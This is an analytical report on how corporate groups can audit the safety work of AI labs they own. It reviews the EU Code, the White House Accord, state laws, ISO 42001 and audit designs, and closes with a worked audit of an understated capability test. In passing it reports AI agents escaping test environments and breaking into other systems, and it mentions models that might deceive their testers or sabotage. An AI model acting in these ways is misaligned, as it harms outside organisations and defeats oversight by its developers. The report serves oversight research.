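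The new chief executive, Bob Dudley, then created a more powerful Safety and Operational Risk division under Bly. It placed its own specialists in operating units and could intervene in technical decisions. The division was a strong second line of defence, but it did not provide independent assurance. In 2012 the board appointed a second independent expert to check BP's progress on the investigation's recommendations. BP's settlement of criminal charges that year also required it to accept an outside process safety monitor for four years.

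### What a safety audit needs

The inquiries into BP were looking for ways to prevent another accident and did not write a general standard for auditors. Their findings and recommendations nevertheless suggest five conditions for an effective safety audit:

1. The auditors understand the technology and also know how to audit. An engineer may recognise a dangerous valve but accept a manager's word that someone has tested it.
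2. They are independent of the site, and some of them come from outside the company.
3. Someone other than the site's managers checks that each finding has been corrected, including its underlying cause.
4. Directors receive results from someone who does not work for the managers responsible, and at least one director has the expertise to question them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with experience in process safety.
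5. The audits cover contractors' work and the company's own decisions about that work. For an AI lab this would include the outside firms that test its models, such as those Alphabet uses, and the choice of which models to send them.

Outside experts can make a large difference to what an audit finds. In March 2006 the Baker Panel's engineers found a fault at Whiting that they considered an imminent hazard. Pressure had built up behind thin metal discs that are meant to burst and release gas before a tower is damaged. With senior managers paying attention, BP investigated quickly and alerted its other refineries, but not every disc was checked. In June the engineers found a related problem at Texas City that the alert should have revealed, and in November Indiana's workplace safety agency cited Whiting for similar faults in another unit.

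The usual reply to criticism of audits is that they only sample, and no auditor can see everything. At Texas City the unit had started up 19 times in the five years before the explosion. The chance that a start-up would fall in any given week was therefore about

19 ÷ 260 ≈ 7%.

Auditors who visited for one week every three years would probably never have watched a start-up, so they can be excused for not seeing the operators depart from the procedure. They should still have read the recorded data from earlier start-ups.

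Audits also cannot replace the work of the people who run a site. The operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 to eight. The Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had weakened safety, and reported that BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2005. The Baker Panel did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Auditors can report that inspections are overdue, but they don't control the budget for inspectors. The same finding may appear in several audits because of an unwritten decision about money. Directors can more easily question that decision if they see the finding alongside the cost of correcting it.

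## What the new AI rules ask of a company that owns a lab

The inquiries into BP made recommendations for one company after its accidents, whereas AI developers now have general rules on who checks their safety work and who hears the results. Most of the drafters seem to have pictured the developer as a single company, so a group that owns a lab has to work out which of its companies must comply and whether the parent's auditors can do the checking. The table briefly answers both questions for six instruments.

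| Instrument | Who has the duty | Is internal assurance required? | Could the parent's auditors supply it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | The model provider that signs | Yes | Yes | European Commission |
| White House Accord | The companies whose executives signed | An internal team must check the controls | Yes, though a safety office could do it instead | Nobody |
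| California SB 53 | The developer that trains the model | No | Yes, if the company chooses | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer that trains the model | No | Yes, if the company chooses | State attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Very probably not | Probably the state attorney general |
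| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whichever part of a company seeks the certificate | Yes | Yes | The certification body |

### Internal assurance in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission (2025) published the code's safety and security chapter in July 2025. Measure 8.1 of that chapter requires a signatory to define four responsibilities:

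1. Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
2. Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents.
3. Support and monitoring of the people who own the risks.
4. Assurance, both "internal and, as appropriate, external", about whether the company's processes and measures are adequate. It goes to the board in its supervisory role or to "another suitable independent body".

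Ownership corresponds to the first of the three lines, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to internal audit. But the measure does not require a company to have an internal audit function. It lists internal assurance providers among the levels of the organisation that should share the responsibilities, but only "if available".

The measure also describes an arrangement that is presumed to satisfy it. The company gives responsibility for assurance to someone suitable, such as "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit" or a sub-committee. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports them, along with outside assurance as appropriate. A signatory may use a different arrangement, but would then have to show that it meets the measure.

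Assurance about adequacy would have to cover whether the lab's tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, as well as dates and signatures. The presumed arrangement also calls for internal assurance work to be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary ties to best practice, the state of the art or something better. An audit function without technical specialists would struggle to meet that standard.

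The head of audit can cite Measure 8.2 when asking for those specialists. It requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. Auditors rarely ask for computing power, but they would need it to repeat a lab's test.

The presumed arrangement for the second line includes at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. Kevin Scott and Brad Smith lead Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. Scott would not fit this role because his job includes AI development, but Smith might.

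The chapter also creates records that an auditor could use. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each model by the time they release it, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report. Unless an exception applies, they must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. They must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and incident records for at least five. A lab's auditors could use these records much as investigators used payment records at Danske Bank. The rule on decisions is looser, since signatories must keep track of key decisions but need not store them in one place until the AI Office asks.

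### Which company signs, and whose board hears

The signature binds the "provider". Someone with authority to commit the provider, such as a senior executive, should sign the form, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Gemini, that appears to be Google rather than the London subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited. The Commission lists the signatory simply as "Google".

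Measure 8.1 does not address groups of companies. If the signatory is a subsidiary whose directors are all executives of the parent, assurance given to its board would not reach anyone independent. The parent's audit committee could probably serve as the "suitable independent body", since the measure lets companies allocate responsibilities to suit their governance structure. Group internal audit could then do the work and report to that committee, as it usually does.

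The Basel Committee says that when a banking group's audit function audits a subsidiary, it must do enough work there for the subsidiary's board to meet its own duties. The code sets no such minimum. A group could name its chief audit executive as the responsible person and still rank the lab among its lowest audit priorities.

Under the presumed arrangement, a specific board committee or a suitable independent body also oversees systemic risk. Alphabet has told shareholders that its whole board oversees AI and that the Risk and Compliance Committee takes up AI risks "as needed". The board might qualify as the independent body, but it would be easier to point a regulator to a committee with a written duty.

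The choice of legal entity could also affect the size of a fine. Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. Suppose that a lab is a subsidiary with €1.5 billion of revenue in a group with €300 billion. The ceiling would be

0.03 × €1.5 billion = €45 million

if only the subsidiary's turnover counted, and

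0.03 × €300 billion = €9 billion

if the group's did. Regulators who fine large companies usually look for the larger figure, and a lab's lawyers would presumably argue for the smaller one.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the 21 companies that have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.1. Its parent, SpaceX, has not signed. Neither has Meta, although its board already has one committee for both internal audit and generative AI, which suits the measure better than the arrangements at Alphabet or Microsoft.

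Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the code to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. If Meta made that comparison, it would have to describe its internal assurance, so the measure may affect it anyway. The Commission also warns that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time and would then be in Meta's position.

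### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

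Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients when she announced the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she later described the safety questions to journalists in Lisbon. The questions covered what the largest companies had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. The companies replied. The first question could cover internal audit, but Virkkunen did not mention audit.

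On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies' incident reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

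Internal auditors could help with this last problem. Even an honest safety team may miss several incidents if it reports only those it happens to notice. Auditors would start with network and computing logs, list every time an agent reached a system outside its test environment, and compare that list with the incidents the company reported.

The AI Act may not cover incidents in testing before a model's release, because it generally exempts research, testing and development at that stage, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Some specialists therefore think that it does not apply to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which summarises reporting by Euronews. A Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the European market. The code is broader because its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents over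 the whole life of a model. An audit executive at a signatory therefore has good reason to include a lab's internal tests in the audit plan without waiting for a court to settle the question.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Neither company is part of a larger technology group, so these cases are unlikely to settle which company's board should receive assurance about a lab that has a parent company.

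Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises an AI system as well as its underlying model if the same provider "or a group company" built both, according to Mondaq. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise both a Microsoft product and the Microsoft model it runs on. If the product ran on an OpenAI model instead, national authorities would generally supervise the product and the AI Office would supervise the model, because Microsoft and OpenAI are not in the same group. Microsoft's internal auditors would then have to track the product under both regulators.

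### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So of the five technology groups, only Google's and xAI's have accepted both the Accord and the EU code's safety chapter.

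Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
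3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes identified problems.

The first layer is clearly first-line work, with some second-line monitoring. The fourth resembles the work of an audit committee, which already hears from internal and external auditors about the accounts. The Accord extends this practice to safety but does not require the audit committee to take on the role. If another committee does, the chief audit executive may not report to it, as is the case with the Microsoft board committee responsible for AI.

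The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. No agency can fine a signatory for ignoring it, though a company that publicly and falsely claims to follow it could face complaints about deceptive statements. The Accord leaves open turning its measures into law over time. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

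### Is the second layer internal audit?

A team that checks whether controls work and follows up on repairs does much of what internal audit does. Mascellino supports this reading. He says the board committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from "the internal and external auditors". The internal auditors would have to be the second layer, since nobody else in the Accord fits the description.

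Other accounts describe the same layer differently. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the committee receives reports from "internal teams" and external auditors, and Crowell & Moring write that the second-layer team is there to check the controls "and to fix any issues". A team that fixes controls belongs to the second line, or even the first, because internal auditors who made the repairs would have to audit their own work the next time.

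The administration's later wording also suggests a second-line team. After officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to "form an internal team" and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company with an established internal audit function would not need to form one, and monitoring is usually the second line's job. The Accord probably allows either a second-line team or an internal audit team, and a lab's existing safety office could fill the role under a new name.

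The difference matters most for the fourth layer, the board committee. If group internal audit is the second layer, the committee gets reports from two sources outside the lab's management. If the lab's safety staff fill that role, the committee's only independent source is the external auditor, and managers may choose that auditor and agree what it examines. Directors could find out which kind of team they have by asking who approves its work plan, who sets its leader's pay, and whether its members designed any of the controls they check.

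Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the third layer on similar grounds. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. She argues that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could hire assessors of very different rigour and both claim to have kept the same promise. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report. This is a familiar problem in auditing, and her commercial interest doesn't weaken the example. Her article focuses on outside assessors, but the Accord is just as vague about the internal team.

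### Deadlines over the new year

The companies set their first deadlines at the December meeting. They agreed to have the internal team and the external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and to announce a process for introducing the internal controls by the same date. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

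Auditors need a standard to judge against before they start work, but on this schedule the team and the outside firm would be in place a month before the standards. They could use the month to learn the systems, but an early report could do little more than describe the controls. The timing is also poor for Alphabet and Meta, whose financial years end on 31 December, when their internal auditors are usually finishing the year's work on Sarbanes-Oxley controls. A separate team would avoid that clash, so companies have a practical reason to leave internal audit out.

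A group also has to decide which company's board is involved. Pichai signed for Google, but the independent directors sit on Alphabet's board, so the committee will have to be one of Alphabet's. Musk signed for xAI, and in December the White House listed SpaceX among the signatories it had met. SpaceX has until June 2027 to make its audit committee fully independent, though it can do so sooner. If that committee reviews xAI's controls in January, some of its members may not yet be independent by the exchange's definition.

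On 4 October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring do not describe any role for it in checking whether signatories keep their commitments.

### How three state laws count a group

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so the revenue of a lab's parent and all the parent's subsidiaries counts.

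Under SB 53, a lab that sells nothing to outsiders counts as large if its parent has $500 million in revenue, and all five technology groups are far above that. A group's size has the opposite effect in Sarbanes-Oxley testing, where a bigger group has a higher materiality threshold, so a small lab is easier to leave out.

Affiliates count towards the threshold, but the duties fall on the developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about its compliance. The framework must describe the developer's "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry it out, and how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could describe internal audit as one of these practices, but the law does not require any independent check. California's attorney general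 can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which could include a false claim that internal audit had reviewed a model.

The effect of SB 53's whistleblower provisions depends on which legal entity is the developer. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. Meta's framework does not include this exception. At Meta the developer is the listed company, so its independent directors should see the reports. If the developer is a subsidiary, such as SpaceX's xAI, it can comply by informing its own directors. SpaceX's audit committee would then see a report only if someone forwarded it, and group internal audit is a sensible choice for that task.

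New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including the $500 million revenue threshold that counts affiliates, and neither law requires internal audit. The laws differ more in supervision, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive reports and require large developers to file information about themselves, including their ownership. The department also supervises banks, so its staff are used to asking how a parent checks a subsidiary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

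Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028, in addition to the kind of transparency and incident reporting that the other two states require. It appears to measure a developer's size in the same way as their laws, but any plausible threshold would include the labs in the five groups.

A parent company's internal auditors would very probably not qualify to carry out the Illinois audit. Alphabet's internal auditors, for example, do not work for Google DeepMind's managers, so they are independent of the lab. But they are not independent of Alphabet, which pays their salaries and profits from the lab's models. A legislature that orders an independent audit as a check on a company most naturally means independence from the whole group. Similarly, American rules for auditors of listed companies generally treat a company and the affiliates it controls as one client.

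The group's internal auditors could still help the outside firm, which might rely on some of their work, such as a list of releases or a sample of approvals, as external auditors do with financial controls. But the group should not hire the same firm both to run its internal safety audits and to carry out the independent audit, because the firm would be checking its own work.

California's governor signed laws in autumn 2026 that separately create a process for validating AI auditors. Proposals for third-party audits go well beyond what any of these states yet requires. xAI may find the Illinois timetable hardest to meet, because SpaceX's first full assessment of its financial controls is also due in early 2028.

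### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. No law requires a company to adopt it. A company that wants a certificate pays an outside certification body, which examines the system, returns for yearly checks and usually renews the certificate every three years. Only the certification body enforces the standard, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

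Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it has been put into practice and maintained. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and must report the results to "relevant" managers. It may use its own staff or an outside party, so a parent's audit function could audit a subsidiary or division.

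These audits can be quite different from a chief audit executive's work. A quality manager or consultant could do them. The clause does not require anyone to send the results to the board, so an organisation could comply every year without its audit committee seeing a report about AI.

The scope of a certificate matters even more in a group. The organisation decides which parts of its business the management system covers. If it belongs to a larger entity, the standard defines "the organisation" as only the part within that scope. A certificate for one Google unit therefore gives no information about Google's other units.

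Google Cloud and Microsoft both hold certificates. Microsoft's list of nine certified products includes none of the MAI models that Microsoft AI develops. A Google certificate for cloud or office products would also not cover Google DeepMind's decisions about training and releasing Gemini, unless its scope included them. A customer of a certified product may well be using a model whose developer the audit did not cover.

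Even a certificate that covered the lab would leave gaps. The certification body samples evidence that the management system works, such as risk assessments, staff training and the handling of complaints, but it does not repeat the lab's tests for biological or cyber risks. The standard also sets no capability thresholds, so a lab could pass with a frontier safety framework whose thresholds were far too high.

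A director who receives such a certificate should ask for the scope statement, the list of the standard's controls that the organisation applies, with its reasons for leaving any out, and the internal audit reports made under clause 9.2. The audit reports would show whether the internal auditors had looked at a model release or only at the paperwork around it.

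## Proposed designs for auditing safety inside a lab

Under the EU code, a company can rely on internal audit for assurance about AI safety, but it has to decide how auditors should examine a lab. Researchers have been proposing designs since 2023, mostly with stand-alone developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, so a technology group would have to adapt them to a lab with a parent company.

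### Schuett's case for internal audit

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made one of the first detailed arguments that AI developers need internal audit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, revised the article in 2024 as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

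He uses "internal audit" to mean the independent function that reports to the board, not any audit by a company's own staff. Researchers who test a colleague's model for the head of research would not count.

Schuett starts from the premise that directors have limited information, since most work part time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report, and might warn, for example, that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

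The 2024 article claims three benefits. Auditors would find weak risk management, directors would be better informed, and employees who saw misconduct would have someone to tell outside their own chain of command. Schuett is most specific about model evaluations, which he thinks could mislead a board in four ways:

1. The lab may never test for a particular dangerous capability.
2. Results in the lab may not predict how the model behaves in use.
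3. The people who test a model are often those who built it, and they have reasons to want a quick release.
4. Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

He suggests that internal auditors review how the lab chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. Auditors with enough technical skill could run their own tests for deception. They could also check whether the lab keeps its promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. A pause would cost so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

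Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a lab's work. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by more weeks or months, and he would have welcomed that delay. He also concedes that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that the benefits of internal audit depend on the individual auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he would hire some from each field and train them in the other.

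Schuett was franker about the evidence in the 2023 version. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but he noted that these differ from the benefits he claims and that the results might not carry over to AI. The revision no longer lists this as a limitation, although it still calls for empirical research. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 86% of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. This result reflects opinion rather than evidence from practice, since Schuett knew of no AGI lab that had such a team.

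In 2023 he also considered whether internal audit might give a false sense of security. He did not expect this to be a major issue, because he doubted that people at labs would rely too much on internal audit. This conclusion seems hasty. At Danske Bank, the people reassured by good audit ratings included the group's compliance staff in Copenhagen, far from the branch. The directors of a lab's parent company would be in a similar position.

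Schuett says little about labs inside larger companies. In 2023 he concluded from proxy statements that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta seemed to have internal audit teams, but that Google DeepMind did not. This treats DeepMind as separate from Alphabet, but it would be more useful to know whether Alphabet's auditors cover it. In 2024 he wrote that, judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He had earlier concluded that Meta seemed to have one, so he presumably meant stand-alone labs, or auditors who examine AI risk.

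His 2023 plan for a stand-alone lab starts with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors, and grows to three to five auditors over two years. At least two people would spend two to four weeks on each audit. They might redo the lab's risk calculations, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone notices.

### How Gomez and colleagues would organise it

Schuett's 2024 article left open how a developer should set up an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues compare the options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), drawing on professional standards, academic literature and examples from other companies. They rated the options low, medium or high using their own judgement and did not test a design at a lab.

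The proposed designs divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine the tests for dangerous capabilities and the filters that block harmful output. System-level audits cover security, monitoring and incident response, and governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and with what information. Model-level audits give the most direct view of the danger, but their results go out of date fastest, they require the rarest skills, and they cause the most delay.

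Governance audits are the cheapest and their results last longest, so they are tempting for a parent company's generalist auditors. But they can fail to reflect what is happening in practice. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had written risk registers and incident procedures, but it had failed to patch a known flaw, which attackers exploited. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most resilient choice, but also the most expensive.

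For staffing, they favour co-sourcing, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. They rate it a low risk for independence, skill and cost, and a medium risk for security. As a precedent, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. Outsiders can evidently review secret work this way, but they depend on the company's answers.

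A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024. SpaceX could do something similar for safety at xAI.

Gomez and colleagues treat an annual audit of high-risk areas as the professional minimum. They would add repeat audits after serious incidents, automated monitoring of some controls, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. They cite data suggesting that major models come out about every 110 days, so a year contains

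365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3 releases.

An annual audit would have several releases to sample. A rapid review could take up half the time between two releases, so a full audit before every launch is unrealistic unless the lab slows its release schedule.

The most useful advice in these designs is about secret information. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that rules exist, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow them. To judge the tests, they need raw results and sometimes the model itself. A lab could let them work in a clean room, a closed computing environment from which they cannot copy anything, and could limit their time and number of queries. Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models under similar limits. If the lab still refuses access, the audit report should describe its assurance as limited.

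The two designs differ on who at board level hears from the auditors. Schuett prefers the audit committee. Gomez and colleagues would have the board approve the audit plan or delegate approval to a committee, typically the risk committee. Alphabet has separate audit and risk committees, but their charters would not stop the chief audit executive from showing the plan to both.

### Assurance levels for outside auditors

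In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent third parties verify developers' claims about safety and security, with deep access to non-public information. Not all 48 authors endorse every claim in the paper. Several work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations might gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

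They define four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Question several versions of one model, read some internal documents, interview key staff | Possible now |
| 2. Moderate | At least some months | Rerun a sample of the lab's own tests, read decision records, interview staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
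| 3. High | Several years | Get full access to models and examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception throughout the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which seriously limits their use to a board that wants to know whether its lab is hiding something.

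They expect outside audits to add to a company's internal safety work, not replace it. In their view, self-assessment falls short because developers cannot foresee every risk and because commercial pressure affects their judgement of how much caution is enough. That pressure also affects a parent company's internal auditors, though less strongly than the lab's own staff. Outside auditors at the moderate level would still need good internal records, including release checklists, logs of concerns that staff escalated, and reports of past incidents, which internal auditors could test first.

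An audit can also reach a conclusion that is accurate for what it examined but doesn't hold for the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an audit of a lab's best-known model could miss a riskier version made for a single customer. Technology groups that release models from several divisions, as Microsoft does, are especially exposed to this error.

### Four arrangements for a group

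A parent company could set up safety auditing in at least four ways. The comparison below applies the proposals to a corporate group, though none was written for one.

| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Access to secret information | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group internal audit with added technical staff | From the lab, but not from the group | Strong on audit method, thin on AI | Broad under most charters, though the lab may resist | Low | Checks the paperwork and misses a bad test |
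| Audit team in the lab, reporting to the lab's leadership and the group's head of audit | Weakest | Knows the lab best | Easiest | Low to medium | Lab leaders soften its findings |
| Separate safety audit unit beside financial audit | From the lab, if it reports to directors | Strongest inside the group | Good, with its own secure workspace | High | Turns into a second safety office |
| External auditors as the main source | Strongest, though the group pays them | Broad experience, less knowledge of the lab | Narrowest, set by contract | High | Examines only what the contract covers |

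Extending group internal audit costs less than one might expect. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to an audit of cyber evaluations, 100 to the filters that block dangerous output and 80 to incident response. If an auditor has about 200 days a year for audits, the three would occupy

280 ÷ 200 = 1.4 auditors.

A very large listed company outside finance has the equivalent of roughly 54 auditors for work other than financial reporting, so this would take less than 3% of their time. A complete plan would cover more risks, but auditors' time is unlikely to be the main constraint.

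Finding auditors with the right skills is the harder problem, and critics of internal audit are right to raise it. Someone who can judge whether a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities is demanding enough can probably earn more and do more interesting work at a lab. Co-sourcing helps, but the chief audit executive still has to know which specialists to hire and when their answers are weak. Skill is less of a problem for system and governance audits, because experience in auditing IT and corporate decisions carries over.

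An audit team inside the lab resembles the Basel arrangement in which a subsidiary bank has its own auditors. If the lab is a division, however, the team would answer to the executives whose decisions it audits. The team could be independent only if the group's head of audit controlled its plan, hiring and pay. Even then, the auditors would work every day beside the people they audit, as Danske Bank's resident auditors did in Estonia.

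A separate safety audit unit could recruit engineers and researchers who would not join a department known for financial audits. Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how its methods for controlling models could fail, and Schuett suggests that skilled internal auditors might do similar work. The unit's experts might start to advise on tests and safeguards, and they would then be auditing their own advice. The unit should also report to directors, whereas BP's plan after the Texas City explosion took overdue findings only as far as the group chief executive.

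Two audit units can both miss a risk that spans their areas. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is both a cybersecurity problem, which group internal audit would normally cover, and a safety problem. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can leave gaps and tire out the directors who read them. Internal auditing standards make the chief audit executive responsible for coordinating with other assurance providers, so the executive should at least see the safety unit's plan.

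Of the four arrangements, only external auditing avoids having the lab audited by people who work for the company that profits from it. That conflict of interest matters less when the group itself would pay for an accident, because its directors then want the truth, and more when the harm would fall on strangers who could never trace it back to the model. Internal audit can tell directors about such a risk but cannot control what they do about it.

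The group usually pays its external auditors too, and could choose a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable firm, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits.

### Auditing one threshold decision

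In a hypothetical case, a lab's safety framework sets a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it could break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The lab uses 40 hacking tasks as a proxy for this ability and treats a model that solves fewer than 20 as below the threshold. A new model solves 16. The release committee accepts the result, and the lab launches the model without the stronger safeguards required above the threshold.

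The auditors would ask for these documents:

1. The framework and the testing procedure that applied on the release date.
2. Computing records of every version of the model, and server records of the version that customers received.
3. The raw test logs, the evaluators' report and the paper that went to the release committee.
4. The committee's minutes, the signed approval, and messages in which staff discussed the score.

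The auditors would interview the evaluator who ran the tests, the head of the evaluation team, an engineer who trained the model and the committee members who approved the release. They should interview the evaluator alone, since she may have doubts she would not mention in front of a manager.

Next they would compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions and find that they match. They would then rerun the 40 tasks exactly as the lab did, and the model would again solve 16. An inexperienced team might stop there and report that the lab's result was correct.

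The logs show that the lab gave the model one attempt at each task, but a real attacker could keep trying. So the auditors run every task many times. They find that the model always solves 14 of the tasks, solves another 10 about one time in five, and never solves the other 16. The chance of failing one of the 10 uncertain tasks five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected scores are therefore

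one attempt: 14 + 10 × 0.2 = 16

five attempts: 14 + 10 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 20.7.

With five attempts, the model would probably reach the mark of 20. The lab could reply that it set the mark with single attempts in mind, which would be a good answer if it had recorded that reason at the time. The auditors look for such a record and find none. They do find a message in which the evaluator warned that one attempt would understate the model's ability, and the committee's paper left this warning out.

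The auditors find that the evidence does not support the lab's conclusion that the model is below the threshold. They recommend that the lab retest the model with a number of attempts it can justify, apply the stronger safeguards in the meantime, and include evaluators' reservations in future committee papers. The report lists a responsible manager and a date for each action. The auditors do not declare that the model has crossed the threshold, because that decision belongs to the lab and they would later have to audit it.

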